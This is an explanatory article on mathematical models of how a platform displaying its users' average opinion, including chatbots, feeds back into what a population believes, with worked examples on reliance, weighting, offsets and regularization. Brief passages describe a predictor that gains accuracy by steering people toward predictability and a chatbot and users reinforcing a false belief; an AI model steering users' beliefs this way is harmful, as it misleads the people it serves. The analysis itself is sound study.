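# How a platform that shows people their own average opinion can steer what a population comes to believe

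## What does it mean for a platform to show people their own average opinion?

Many websites combine their users' opinions into one figure and show it to those same users. A familiar example is the average star rating on a restaurant's page. People who rate the restaurant later see the average first, some of them lean toward it, and their ratings go into the next average. Sociologists, economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of this kind of loop, mostly to find out where opinions settle in the long run and how much the platform's choices affect the result.

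Suppose four diners have rated a restaurant 5, 5, 4 and 4, so the page shows 4.5. A fifth diner had a poor meal and would have given it a 2, but after seeing the 4.5 decides the kitchen must have had an off night and gives it a 3. The page now shows 4.2, where independent ratings would have produced 4.0. The sixth diner sees the 4.2, so part of the fifth diner's extra point carries over into the next rating. How far real raters behave like this is an empirical question. Modelers assume that people move toward the displayed average by some fixed amount and work out the consequences.

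### Systems that resemble the loop

Star ratings fit the description well, except that most diners rate a restaurant only once, so the site averages a changing crowd. Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events, is a closer fit. It combines their forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and forecasters can look at that figure and revise their own. The company sees this feedback as a strength, and its *Less Noise, More Truth* describes forecasters learning from one another's comments and refining their estimates. Unlike restaurant ratings, Metaculus questions eventually get an answer, and the site scores forecasters against it, which gives them a reason to resist the crowd when they think it is wrong.

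Election polls also show people their own average opinion, since the share of voters who back a candidate is an average of ones and zeros. Voters may respond by joining the leader (a bandwagon effect) or by rallying to whoever is behind (an underdog effect). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Herbert Simon considered both effects in 1954. Models in this field mostly assume the bandwagon effect.

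Recommender systems, which predict how much each person will like a film or a product, fit this description less closely. The prediction differs from user to user, and users often see only the items it selects, not the number itself. But the prediction still draws on other people's opinions. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* gives the example of a shopper who browses five products on Amazon and buys a laptop. A stranger who looks at the same five products the next day will probably be recommended that laptop, so the first shopper has influenced the second without any contact between them.

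Chatbots are the newest case and the hardest to classify. They learn from text that people wrote, people read their answers, and some of what those people write next goes into later training. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that developers mostly tune a chatbot to all its users at once, whereas a recommender adapts to each user separately. In that respect a chatbot is closer to a single shared average. But its answers draw on much more than its users' current opinions, and it does not present them as an average. People reading a restaurant's star rating know that it comes from other diners, while chatbot users, Qiu and colleagues note, tend to see the chatbot as an objective third party and may mistake their own views, repeated back to them, for new evidence.

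### Opinions, predictions and reliance

All the models represent a person's *opinion* on one question as a number, x, usually between 0 and 1. For example, 0 might mean complete opposition to a policy and 1 complete support. The *innate opinion*, x*, is the view the person would hold without any influence from the platform or other people. Nobody observes it directly. The platform has data only on the opinions people express, which may already be influenced by what it showed them earlier.

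The *aggregate prediction*, f, is the single number the platform computes from its users' opinions and shows to them. The plain average is the simplest choice, but a platform can give some users more weight than others, deliberately or because some people post more. A user's *training weight*, q, is that user's share of the total weight. The platform can also update f quickly or slowly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this speed by a *persistence*, ρ, the share of its previous output that the platform keeps at each update. With ρ = 0.9, the new output is 90% previous output and 10% current average.

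Finally, *platform reliance*, β, is the weight that a user gives to what the platform shows. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, who call it platform susceptibility, use the rule

x = (1 − β) x* + β f.

If β = 0.5, someone with an innate opinion of 0.2 who sees a prediction of 0.6 will express an opinion of 0.4. If β = 0, they ignore the prediction, and if β = 1, they repeat it.

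### Two older models of social influence

The recent work adds a platform to models of people talking to each other. The simpler of these models is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. DeGroot (1974) considered a group of experts who each have an estimate of some unknown quantity and want to agree on a common one. The social psychologist John French had published a special case in 1956. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, French was interested in power, meaning whose initial opinion counts for most in what the group ends up thinking.

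In each round, every person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, usually including their own:

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t).

The weight w_ij says how much person i listens to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change.

In a network of three people, Ada and Cleo each know Ben but not each other. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with the average of their own and those of the people they know. Ada starts at 1 and the other two at 0. After one round, Ada, Ben and Cleo are at 1/2, 1/3 and 0, and after two they are at 5/12, 5/18 and 1/6. Ada's opinion has now reached Cleo through Ben. If the rounds continue, all three opinions approach 2/7, or about 0.29. Proskurnikov and Tempo, who use this network as an example, calculate that the starting opinions of Ada, Ben and Cleo count for 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7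 of the final one. Ben's counts for more because he knows both of the others. If he had started at 1 and the others at 0, the group would have settled on 3/7.

Repeated averaging always produces a *consensus*, a state in which everyone holds the same opinion, if influence can travel from anyone to anyone, directly or through others, and at least one person gives some weight to their own current view. Without the second condition, consensus can fail. *The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the example of a person who listens only to two others, while those two listen only to that person. If the first starts at 1 and the others at 0, they swap opinions for ever.

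That is an awkward result, because real groups go on disagreeing for years. Sociologists have worried about the mismatch since the 1960s. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, dealt with it by letting the conditions that formed a person's first opinion keep acting on that person in every later round. In the form now usual, with the innate opinion standing for those conditions, the rule is

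x_i(t+1) = (1 − α) x*_i + α × (the weighted average from DeGroot's rule).

Here α is *peer susceptibility*, the weight a person gives to the opinions of people they know, though the weighted average may also include the person's own current opinion, as it does for Ada. The rule is DeGroot's when α = 1, and people ignore each other's opinions when α = 0.

If Ada, Ben and Cleo keep the same starting opinions and network, and α is 1/2 for all of them, their opinions settle at about 0.72, 0.15 and 0.05. Ada has moved somewhat toward Ben, and Ben slightly toward her, but they still disagree. The three cannot settle on a common opinion c, because each person's next opinion would then be (1 − α)x* + αc, which equals c only if that person's innate opinion x* was also c.

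Friedkin and Johnsen wanted to show that the same process can produce either conformity or conflict, so sociologists did not need a separate theory for each. Their model also has more evidence behind it than most of its kind. Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments on small and medium-sized groups have supported it, though a discussion group is very different from a platform with millions of users.

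### Anchored and unanchored users

With a platform in the picture, the difference between the two models becomes a difference between two kinds of user. *Anchored users* start each round from their innate opinion and move part of the way toward the prediction. Wu and colleagues, who build on Friedkin and Johnsen, assume users of this kind. (The anchor is the person's own original view. Psychologists who speak of "anchoring" often mean the pull of a displayed number, which is nearly the reverse.) *Unanchored users* start each round from their latest opinion, whatever has happened to it in the meantime. Acemoglu and colleagues, who build on DeGroot, assume these. Leaving friends aside, an unanchored user follows the rule

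x(t+1) = (1 − β) x(t) + β f(t),

which looks almost the same as the anchored rule and behaves very differently.

Suppose a person has an innate opinion of 0.2 and a reliance of β = 0.25, and, for simplicity, that the platform shows 0.8 every time. If the person is anchored, they express 0.35 in every round. If they are unanchored, they express 0.35, then 0.46, then 0.55, and reach about 0.77 after ten rounds. Their innate opinion has three quarters of the weight after one round but only about 6 percent after ten. A low reliance therefore permanently limits the platform's effect on an anchored user, but only slows it for an unanchored one.

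Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the case. Every diner has a fresh experience of the meal to start from, so restaurant ratings look anchored. Somebody who follows the polls for months, or asks a chatbot about the same political question every few weeks, may no longer have a separate memory of what they thought at the start. Most people are presumably somewhere in between, and differ from topic to topic. Neither group of researchers measures this. Each assumes one answer in its model, and several of their conclusions depend on it.

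### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning researchers call the platform's side of the loop performative prediction, meaning a prediction that influences the outcome it is meant to predict (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, *Performative Prediction*). In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention traffic services, where a forecast of an empty road attracts drivers who then fill it.

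A public prediction can be correct even when publishing it changes the outcome, as Simon and, independently, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose that when a pollster publishes a share p for a candidate, the candidate's actual support becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. Publishing 50 percent produces 55 percent, and publishing 55 percent in the next poll produces 57.5 percent. The figures approach 60 percent, and if the pollster publishes 60 percent, actual support is also 60 percent. Such a point exists whenever the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps.

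Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction like the 60 percent *performatively stable* because the platform has no reason to change it after seeing the opinions it produced. In practice, companies deal with shifting data by retraining their models on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable measures of error, retraining leads to a stable prediction if people do not react too sharply to small changes in the prediction.

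A stable prediction is accurate in the narrow sense that it matches the data, but the data would have been different under another prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe. A stable prediction also doesn't always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias shifts slightly toward whatever the forecaster announces. With one choice of numbers in their formulas, a coin that would land heads 70 percent of the time if the announcement had no effect has a stable forecast of about 72.2 percent. But the forecaster does very slightly better by announcing 75 percent. The coin then lands heads 72.5 percent of the time, so the announcement is a little off, but a more biased coin is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds.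 So a platform that cares only about accuracy can have a motive to push people toward being predictable.

### Agreement, the value agreed on, and truth

People can still disagree when the displayed average is stable. Three anchored users with innate opinions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a reliance of one half will express 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 when shown an average of 0.5. Their average is still 0.5, so the display does not need to change. A platform's power depends on where opinions, or at least their long-run average, settle, rather than on how widely they are spread. A platform could change either the spread or the average without changing the other.

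Whether the value people agree on is true is a separate question. To make it precise, Acemoglu and colleagues suppose that each person starts with one noisy but unbiased reading of some fact, and that all the readings are equally reliable. The sensible estimate is then the plain average of the readings, and they measure how far the eventual consensus lies from it. Under DeGroot's rule, Ada, Ben and Cleo all end up at 2/7, while the plain average of their starting opinions was 1/3. They are off by about 0.05 only because Ben's reading had more than a third of the weight. With three people, even the plain average may be far from the truth. In a very large group it should be close, but Wolitzky shows that the consensus will also be close to the truth only if no single person's influence remains large as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues go further and describe conditions under which users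 and a chatbot, each treating the other as an independent source, become confident of something false.

Some opinions are neither correct nor incorrect, so their average can't be wrong. Wu and colleagues run simulations on one such case, the attitudes to smoking that members of a social network had expressed in their profiles, to study how far apart those attitudes end up and what moves them. A forecast on Metaculus, however, can be checked against the outcome, because the event will either happen or not.

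## How does the platform's prediction enter the equilibrium?

In the simplest version of the loop, users have no contact with each other. The platform averages their latest opinions, giving every user the same training weight, and shows everyone the undistorted result. Users react to it, and the platform averages again. The average opinion can still end up far from where it started, depending on which users pay attention to the average they are shown.

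### Anchored users

An anchored user with innate opinion x_i* and reliance β_i responds to a displayed average f with

x_i = (1 − β_i) x_i* + β_i f.

The loop comes to rest when f equals the average of the opinions it produces. With n users, those opinions must then add up to nf:

nf = Σ(1 − β_i) x_i* + f Σβ_i.

Since n − Σβ_i is the same as Σ(1 − β_i), moving the last term to the left and dividing gives

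f = Σ(1 − β_i) x_i* / Σ(1 − β_i).

The long-run average is therefore a weighted average of innate opinions, where each person's weight is 1 − β_i, so the people who rely least on the platform count most. Someone with a reliance of 0.9 has a tenth of the weight of someone who ignores the display, even though the platform treats the two equally. Nine-tenths of the first person's expressed opinion is the platform's own number, which returns to the platform as input, and only a tenth is that person's own view.

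If everyone has the same reliance (below 1), the factor 1 − β cancels and the long-run average is just the innate average. People above the display move down, people below it move up, and the changes cancel out. Wu and colleagues prove that this still holds when users also have friends, as long as everyone has the same number of friends and is equally open to them.

Unequal reliance doesn't always move the average either. The size of the shift is

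f − (innate average) = −Cov(β, x*) / (1 − β̄),

where β̄ is the average reliance and Cov(β, x*) is the covariance, which is positive if people with higher opinions tend to rely more on the platform and negative if they tend to rely less. If trusting users are spread evenly across the range of opinion, the covariance is zero and the average stays put. Otherwise it moves away from whichever side trusts the platform more. In their main simulations Wu and colleagues draw each person's reliance at random, without regard to opinion, so this effect has little chance to appear there.

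### An example with two groups

Suppose 60 percent of users oppose a policy, with an innate opinion of 0.2 and a reliance of 0.8. The other 40 percent support it, with an innate opinion of 0.8 and a reliance of 0.4. The average innate opinion is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is the first number everyone sees.

The opponents respond by moving up to 0.392 and the supporters by moving down to 0.656. There are more opponents and each of them moves further, so the average rises to about 0.498. The platform shows the new figure, which pulls the opponents up again. In the long run the opponents' total weight is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the supporters' is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which gives

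f = (0.12 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.8) / 0.36 = 0.60.

The table follows both groups, and also shows what would happen if the same people were unanchored.

| After round | Anchored opponents | Anchored supporters | Anchored average | Unanchored opponents | Unanchored supporters | Unanchored average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.440 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.656 | 0.498 | 0.392 | 0.656 | 0.498 |
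| 2 | 0.438 | 0.679 | 0.534 | 0.476 | 0.593 | 0.523 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.709 | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.547 | 0.541 |
| Long run | 0.520 | 0.720 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.543 |

If opinions above 0.5 count as support for the policy, the anchored opponents now slightly support it, so a population that was 60 percent opposed has become one where everyone is at least slightly in favor. The supporters fall to 0.656 in the first round, then regain a little under half of that loss as the display rises toward them.

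The anchored groups are 0.2 apart at the end, compared with 0.6 at the start, and they get no closer. Subtracting f from both sides of the anchored rule gives

x_i − f = (1 − β_i)(x_i* − f),

so each person keeps a fixed share of their original distance from the display. Anyone with a reliance below 1 whose innate opinion differs from f will go on differing from it. The overall variance of opinion can't rise in this model, but particular people can move apart. Two users who both start at 0.2, one with a reliance of 0.8 and the other with none, will end up disagreeing because only one of them listened.

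The distance between the display and its final value shrinks each round by a factor equal to the average reliance, here 0.64. After ten rounds, about 1 percent of the distance is left. With an average reliance of 0.9, it would be about 35 percent. Wu and colleagues find that higher reliance also slows convergence in their network model, although there the reliance of the most reliant user determines the speed.

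### Unanchored users

Unanchored users start from their latest opinion, so in each round user i moves by β_i (f − x_i). Dividing that movement by β_i leaves f − x_i, and these differences add up to zero across all users because f is their average. The sum Σ x_i/β_i therefore never changes, even though the individual opinions do. If everyone eventually agrees on a value c, that sum must equal c Σ 1/β_i, and so

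c = Σ(x_i(0)/β_i) / Σ(1/β_i),

where x_i(0) is the person's starting opinion. The weights are now 1/β_i. Once again the least reliant count most, because they are still close to where they started when the others reach them. Equal reliance again leaves the average alone. In the example, the opponents' total weight is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the supporters' is 0.4/0.4 = 1, so the consensus is 0.95/1.75, or about 0.543.

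Each supporter counts for three times as much as an opponent if users are anchored, but only twice as much if they are unanchored, so the anchored average moves further in this case. This does not hold in general. If the opponents' reliance were 0.4 and the supporters' 0.1, the anchored average would settle at 0.50 and the unanchored consensus at about 0.64. An anchored person who ignores the display has a weight of only 1, one person's ordinary share, whereas an unanchored person's weight grows without limit as their reliance approaches zero. If exactly one unanchored user never changes their opinion, all the others end up holding it.

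### When people rely on the platform completely

If every β is 1, the anchored formula becomes zero divided by zero. Everyone repeats the displayed number, so their average opinion always equals it. Any common value is therefore an equilibrium, and the first number shown determines which one people reach. If the platform started with a guess of 0.9, it would collect opinions of 0.9 and see no error in its prediction.

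*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) reaches a similar result in a different way. It describes "trackers", people who do whatever they expect most others to do, like depositors who withdraw their money from a bank if they think other depositors will. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, there is a continuous range of equilibria, and the forecaster's announcement selects one of them.

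In theory, reliance slightly below 1 has quite different consequences from reliance of exactly 1. Suppose the anchored opponents have a reliance of 0.998 and the supporters 0.994. Their individual weights, 0.002 and 0.006, are in the same ratio as before, so the average still settles at 0.60 no matter what the platform shows first, and the two groups almost agree. But if both reliances were exactly 1 and the platform opened with the true average, everyone would stay at 0.44. The value that people approach as reliance nears 1 therefore depends on which group's reliance gets there faster. Wu and colleagues prove that opinions in their network model approach consensus when all reliances rise to 1 together. When the reliances differ, they need an extra assumption about relative speeds, presumably for this reason.

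In practice the distinction may matter less, because the display approaches equilibrium so slowly. With reliances of 0.998 and 0.994, it takes about 190 rounds to move halfway to 0.60. In an extreme case, a platform has a million users, one of whom ignores the display while the rest repeat it. Everyone eventually adopts that one person's opinion, but each round closes only a millionth of the gap. With daily updates, closing half of it would take about 1,900 years, so for practical purposes the first number displayed determines what people believe.

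The first number the platform shows affects the opinion unanchored users settle on, at any level of reliance. If a fault made the platform show the original two groups 0.9 in the first round and the true average from then on, unanchored users would agree on about 0.81 instead of 0.54. For anchored users, the effect of the mistake would gradually fade, and their average would return to 0.60.

Opinions stay bounded in this model because a user who gives more weight to the display gives less to their own view. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes without that restriction, such as the time people spend watching a video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the watch time the platform predicted. The outcome is a fixed signal plus some multiple of the latest prediction. If the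 multiple is exactly 1 and the signal is positive, no stable prediction exists, because every round adds the signal again.

### The general condition for stability

The equation for f is a special case of the condition that Perdomo and colleagues use to define performative stability. Let D(f) be the distribution of opinions that appears after the platform shows f, and let ℓ(g, x) be the error of a prediction g when the opinion turns out to be x. A prediction f is stable if

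f minimizes E[ℓ(g, x)] over all possible g, with x drawn from D(f).

The condition means that once people have reacted to f, no other number fits their opinions better. If the platform measures error by the squared difference, the number that best fits a fixed set of opinions is their average, so f must equal the average of D(f).

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires that people not react too sharply. When the prediction is a single number and the loss is squared error, this means that changing the display by one unit must shift the distribution of opinions by less than one unit. In the mean-display model with anchored users, the shift is exactly β̄, the average reliance, so the theorem guarantees convergence whenever β̄ is below 1. The rate it gives matches the 0.64 per round in the example.

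As with the biased coin described earlier, the stable prediction does not have the smallest error. In the two-group example, a platform that took people's reactions into account would show about 0.71, which lowers the average squared error from 0.0096 to about 0.0074. The opponents will follow the display almost anywhere, so placing it near the supporters, who follow it less, reduces the total error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower error: learning what people currently think and steering them toward something easier to predict. Our averaging platform does only the first on purpose, but it also moves people's opinions.

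### Can a published forecast be right?

Economists argued about this long before platforms existed. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern held that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because people would respond to any forecast with enough authority by changing their economic activity, which would change the outcome. A forecaster who tried to allow for this reaction would have to publish a different forecast, and people would react to that one too.

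Two proofs from 1954 showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Simon proved this for election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved it for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody else hears and therefore changes nothing, from a public one. If R(p) is the outcome when the forecaster publishes p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast comes true when R(p) = p.

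Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing. The horizontal axis of a square shows the forecast, the vertical axis shows the outcome, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The outcome of publishing 0 is a point on the left edge, and the outcome of publishing 1 is a point on the right edge. Any continuous curve that joins these points within the square must touch or cross the diagonal. Each point where they meet is a forecast that comes true. The argument works for an underdog effect as well as for a bandwagon. For example, if publishing a forecast p makes a candidate's support 0.8 − 0.5p, a forecast of about 53 percent will be correct.

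The mean-display model with anchored users can be plotted in the same square. In the two-group example, its response is the straight line R(f) = 0.216 + 0.64f, which crosses the diagonal once, at 0.60. If users rely completely on the displayed mean, the line coincides with the diagonal, so every number is an equilibrium.

A forecaster may be unable to find a correct public forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Suppose a forecaster announces that 7/8 of a group will cooperate, knowing that actual cooperation will be half of whatever is announced. The public forecast is wrong, though the forecaster can privately predict the correct figure, 7/16. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a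 model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

The objection about knowledge has less force against a platform that updates repeatedly, because it can keep publishing the latest average until the figure stops changing, without knowing how much anyone relies on it. This works if people don't overreact. When the average opinion responds linearly to the published figure, Hardt's condition for convergence is that the slope lies between −1 and 1. If an underdog effect makes the slope less than −1, a correct forecast can still exist, but successive polls will swing further and further from it until they reach the limits of the scale.

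### Responses that jump

The pencil argument also requires that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden change in the outcome. Real responses often violate this because people and institutions act on thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff are noticeably more likely to graduate than students just above it. The paper also gives an invented example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher, so no single forecast can be right. A forecaster who always publishes the last outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

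Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts are possible even then, if the forecaster can choose at random between several. For example, suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. Any fixed forecast is off by a point. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50 percent and slightly more than 50 percent will be a point too low half the time and a point too high the other half, and so right on average.

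The general method begins with an algorithm that makes forecasts one after another and observes each outcome. Such algorithms can keep their accumulated errors small even against an opponent who chooses every outcome after seeing the forecast. The forecaster saves the rules the algorithm used and picks one at random for each new case. The average error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, however people respond, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range. This result is stronger than those of 1954 because Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani asked for a prediction that equals the outcome on average, while Perdomo's method can also make the two match within many groups of people. Farina and Perdomo extend randomization to predictions that change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes.

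Perdomo gives this kind of accuracy less weight than earlier researchers did. In the coin-tossing example, the forecaster is right on average, but the event is close to a fair coin flip and the forecast explains essentially none of the variation. The squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in that setting. Forecasting 0 or 1 instead would cut it to 0.01, because the event would then almost never or almost always happen. The forecaster has nearly complete control over the event, but someone comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would see only a well-calibrated prediction of something uncertain.

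The same is true of the platform that settles at 0.60, where the displayed average is exactly right even though the display has raised it by 0.16. A second population, in which 60 percent have an innate opinion of 0.52, 40 percent have one of 0.72 and everyone ignores the platform, would express the same opinions and produce the same average. Comparing the display with those opinions would not distinguish the two populations. Hardt shows that the strength of the feedback can be calculated from three successive predictions, but only while the display is still changing. In the two-group example, the display first rises by 0.0576 and then by 0.0369, and the ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.64, is the average reliance.

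## Does the long-run opinion depend on what the platform chooses?

Instead of showing everyone a plain average, the platform could count some users more than others, add a small amount to the average, mix in a number of its own, or begin with a guess. In the model without peers, a few lines of algebra give the long-run effect of each choice. Most of the formulas are derived from the anchored and unanchored rules, because the published papers concentrate on richer models.

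### Counting some users more than others

Platforms rarely give everyone the same weight in training. Some groups post more, are more visible online, or attract more engagement, as Acemoglu and colleagues note.

Suppose the platform shows f = Σ q_i x_i, where the training weights q_i add up to 1. For anchored users, replacing each x_i with (1 − β_i) x_i* + β_i f and solving for f gives

f = Σ q_i(1 − β_i) x_i* / Σ q_i(1 − β_i).

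Unanchored users move by β_i(f − x_i) in each round. The sum Σ q_i x_i/β_i therefore changes by Σ q_i(f − x_i), which is zero because f is the weighted average. Since that sum never changes, the consensus must be

c = Σ (q_i/β_i) x_i(0) / Σ (q_i/β_i).

In both cases, a user's training weight multiplies the influence they have from low reliance. In the earlier example, 60 percent of users oppose a policy (innate opinion 0.2, reliance 0.8) and 40 percent support it (innate opinion 0.8, reliance 0.4). If each opponent posts twice as much as each supporter and the platform weights users by how much they post, the anchored display settles at 0.50 instead of 0.60, and the unanchored consensus falls from 0.543 to 0.44.

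With anchored users, a weighted display no longer equals the population's plain average. The platform shows 0.50, but the opponents hold 0.44 and the supporters 0.68, so the plain average is about 0.54. If all n users have the same reliance β, a user with training weight q_i has a weight of (1 − β)/n + βq_i in the plain long-run average. An anchored user whose posts the platform ignores still has a weight of (1 − β)/n, because they keep some of their own view, whereas an unanchored user with a training weight of zero has no influence on the consensus.

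A platform could choose weights that cancel the effect of unequal reliance, but it would need to know how much each group relies on it. For unanchored users, it could make each person's weight proportional to their reliance. The doubled weight for opponents happens to do this, which is why the consensus of 0.44 equals the original average. To keep the plain average of anchored users at 0.44, the platform would have to count each opponent six times as much as each supporter, and it would then display 0.35.

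### Adding a constant

Now suppose the platform adds a fixed amount b to the true average. A marketplace that earns more when products look popular might do this without anybody deciding to mislead customers. If its software chooses the displayed number g to minimize the squared error minus a small bonus of 2bg, which rewards higher numbers, it will display exactly the average plus b.

When all anchored users have the same reliance, their average opinion x̄ must satisfy x̄ = (1 − β)x̄* + β(x̄ + b), where x̄* is the innate average. Solving for x̄ gives

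x̄ = x̄* + βb/(1 − β).

In the first round, the displayed average is too high by b, and opinion rises by βb. The platform then measures the raised opinion and adds b again, so opinion rises by a further β²b, then β³b, and so on. The long-run rise is 1/(1 − β) times the first-round rise. With β = 0.5 this multiplier is 2 and opinion settles b higher, while with β = 0.9 it is 10 and opinion settles 9b higher.

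The same multiplier appears in Hardt's model of watch time, where the stable prediction is the signal divided by 1 − β. With β = 0.9, a video's predicted watch time settles at ten times what its quality alone would produce. Innate opinions are not inflated in this way, because people who rely more on the display give their own view less weight, and the resulting factor 1 − β in front of x* cancels the multiplier. The platform's offset has no such factor, so the multiplier still applies to it.

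The end of the scale can limit how far opinion shifts. With an innate average of 0.4 and β = 0.9, an offset of 0.02 moves opinion to 0.58, and an offset of 0.05 moves it to 0.85. For an offset of 0.1, the formula gives 1.3, but the platform can't display an average above 1, so opinion stops at 0.94.

When opinions are unanchored, the average rises by βb every round until the display reaches the end of the scale, and everyone's opinion then gradually approaches that end. The size of the offset b only affects how long this takes. With b = 0.02 and β = 0.25, an average that starts at 0.4 rises by 0.005 per round, so the display reaches 1 after 116 rounds.

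### Pulling the display toward a target

A platform might also blend the true average with some fixed number s, giving s a share ω of the display:

f = (1 − ω)x̄ + ωs.

This need not be sinister. A ratings site may pull the score of a restaurant with few reviews toward the citywide average, which is a standard way to avoid extreme scores based on three customers. Putting the blended display into the anchored rule, again with equal reliance, gives

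x̄ = [(1 − β)x̄* + βωs] / (1 − β + βω).

The target's long-run weight is therefore βω/(1 − β + βω), which can be much larger than ω. With β = 0.9, ω = 0.1, an innate average of 0.4 and a target of 0.8, the target makes up only a tenth of the displayed value but has 47 percent of the long-run weight. Opinion settles near 0.589, while the platform displays 0.611. Comparing the two would show an error of about 0.02, although the platform has moved opinion by 0.19 from the innate average.

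The ratio between those figures doesn't depend on the method of distortion. Rearranging the anchored rule gives

x̄ − x̄* = [β/(1 − β)] (f − x̄),

so with equal reliance the shift in opinion is always β/(1 − β) times the remaining error in the display. At β = 0.9 that is nine times. At β = 0.2 it is a quarter, and a platform would have to misreport the average by 0.76 to move opinion by 0.19.

For unanchored users the target's weight is 1, however small ω is, as long as nobody ignores the display. Each round moves the average a fraction βω of the way to the target s, and nothing moves it back. With β = 0.9 and ω = 0.1, the distance halves in about seven rounds. With β = 0.1 and ω = 0.01, halving it takes almost 700 rounds, or more than thirteen years if the platform updates weekly.

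The platform can steer the average opinion by showing a distorted number to only some users. Wu and colleagues consider a platform that always predicts s for one user and predicts everyone else's opinion correctly. In their model, each user sees a prediction of their own opinion, so the effect reaches other people only through friendships. When users see a shared average, the effect spreads even without friendships. If a tenth of users see 0.8 and the other nine tenths see the true average, the equation for x̄ is the same as when everyone sees a display with ω = 0.1, so x̄ again settles at 0.589.

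A platform can also introduce a target through a technical setting. Engineers often use regularization, a penalty that discourages large predictions. In Hardt's version, the platform minimizes the squared error plus δf², and the best prediction is the average divided by 1 + δ. Hardt recommends such penalties because they make retraining converge even when feedback is very strong. However, the penalty also pulls the displayed average toward a target of zero, with ω = δ/(1 + δ). If β = 0.9 and the innate average is 0.4, a δ of only 0.05 lowers long-run opinion to 0.28. Unanchored opinion would go to zero.

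Hardt shows that the distortion is reversible in theory. A platform that knows β can recover the unpenalized stable prediction by multiplying the penalized one by (1 + δ − β)/(1 − β), which here turns a display of about 0.27 back into 0.40. Hardt also notes that the penalty keeps alternatives in the same order. That may be enough for ranking videos, but it is less reassuring for opinions, because on a second question with an innate average of 0.6, opinion would settle at 0.42, below the midpoint of 0.5. Many engineers leave the overall average out of the penalty, which would avoid this problem.

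### The first number and the speed of updating

A platform has to choose what to show first, before it has any reactions to learn from. It also chooses its persistence ρ, and a high ρ means it updates slowly. For unanchored users, these two choices together affect the long-run opinion.

Suppose everyone has the same reliance, and users and platform update at the same moment, each responding to the other's previous value, as Acemoglu and colleagues assume. The output f changes by (1 − ρ)(x̄ − f), and average opinion changes by β(f − x̄). The quantity βf + (1 − ρ)x̄ therefore stays constant. When everyone finally agrees on c, it equals (β + 1 − ρ)c, so

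c = [β f(0) + (1 − ρ) x̄(0)] / (β + 1 − ρ).

The aggregator's first output keeps a weight of β/(β + 1 − ρ) for ever. With β = 0.5, that weight is a third if the platform forgets its old output completely at each update (ρ = 0), and five sixths if it keeps 90 percent. A slow aggregator repeats its opening guess for many rounds, and meanwhile its users move toward it. (If the platform waits for users to react before it averages, as in the earlier examples, the weight is β/(β + (1 − ρ)(1 − β)), which is simply β when ρ = 0.)

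Acemoglu and colleagues set the platform's first output equal to the weighted average of users' own initial beliefs, so the platform has no independent opening guess. Without a network, their closed-form solution gives user i a weight proportional to q_i(1 + (1 − ρ)/β_i). The speed of updating therefore matters only if some users rely on the platform more than others. With equal training weights, the unanchored opponents and supporters agree on about 0.505 when ρ = 0 and on about 0.455 when updating is slower, at ρ = 0.9. Slow updating keeps them closer to the original average of 0.44 because the platform keeps repeating the figure it computed before anyone had reacted.

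An independent start seems more realistic for a chatbot than for a star average. A chatbot's first version learned from text that people wrote before it had any users, whereas the first star average comes from the first customers' ratings.

The first number eventually stops affecting anchored users with β below 1, but its influence can last a long time. With equal reliance, and a platform that averages after users react, the remaining gap is multiplied by 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − β) each round. At β = 0.9, it halves in about seven rounds if ρ = 0 and in 69 rounds if ρ = 0.9.

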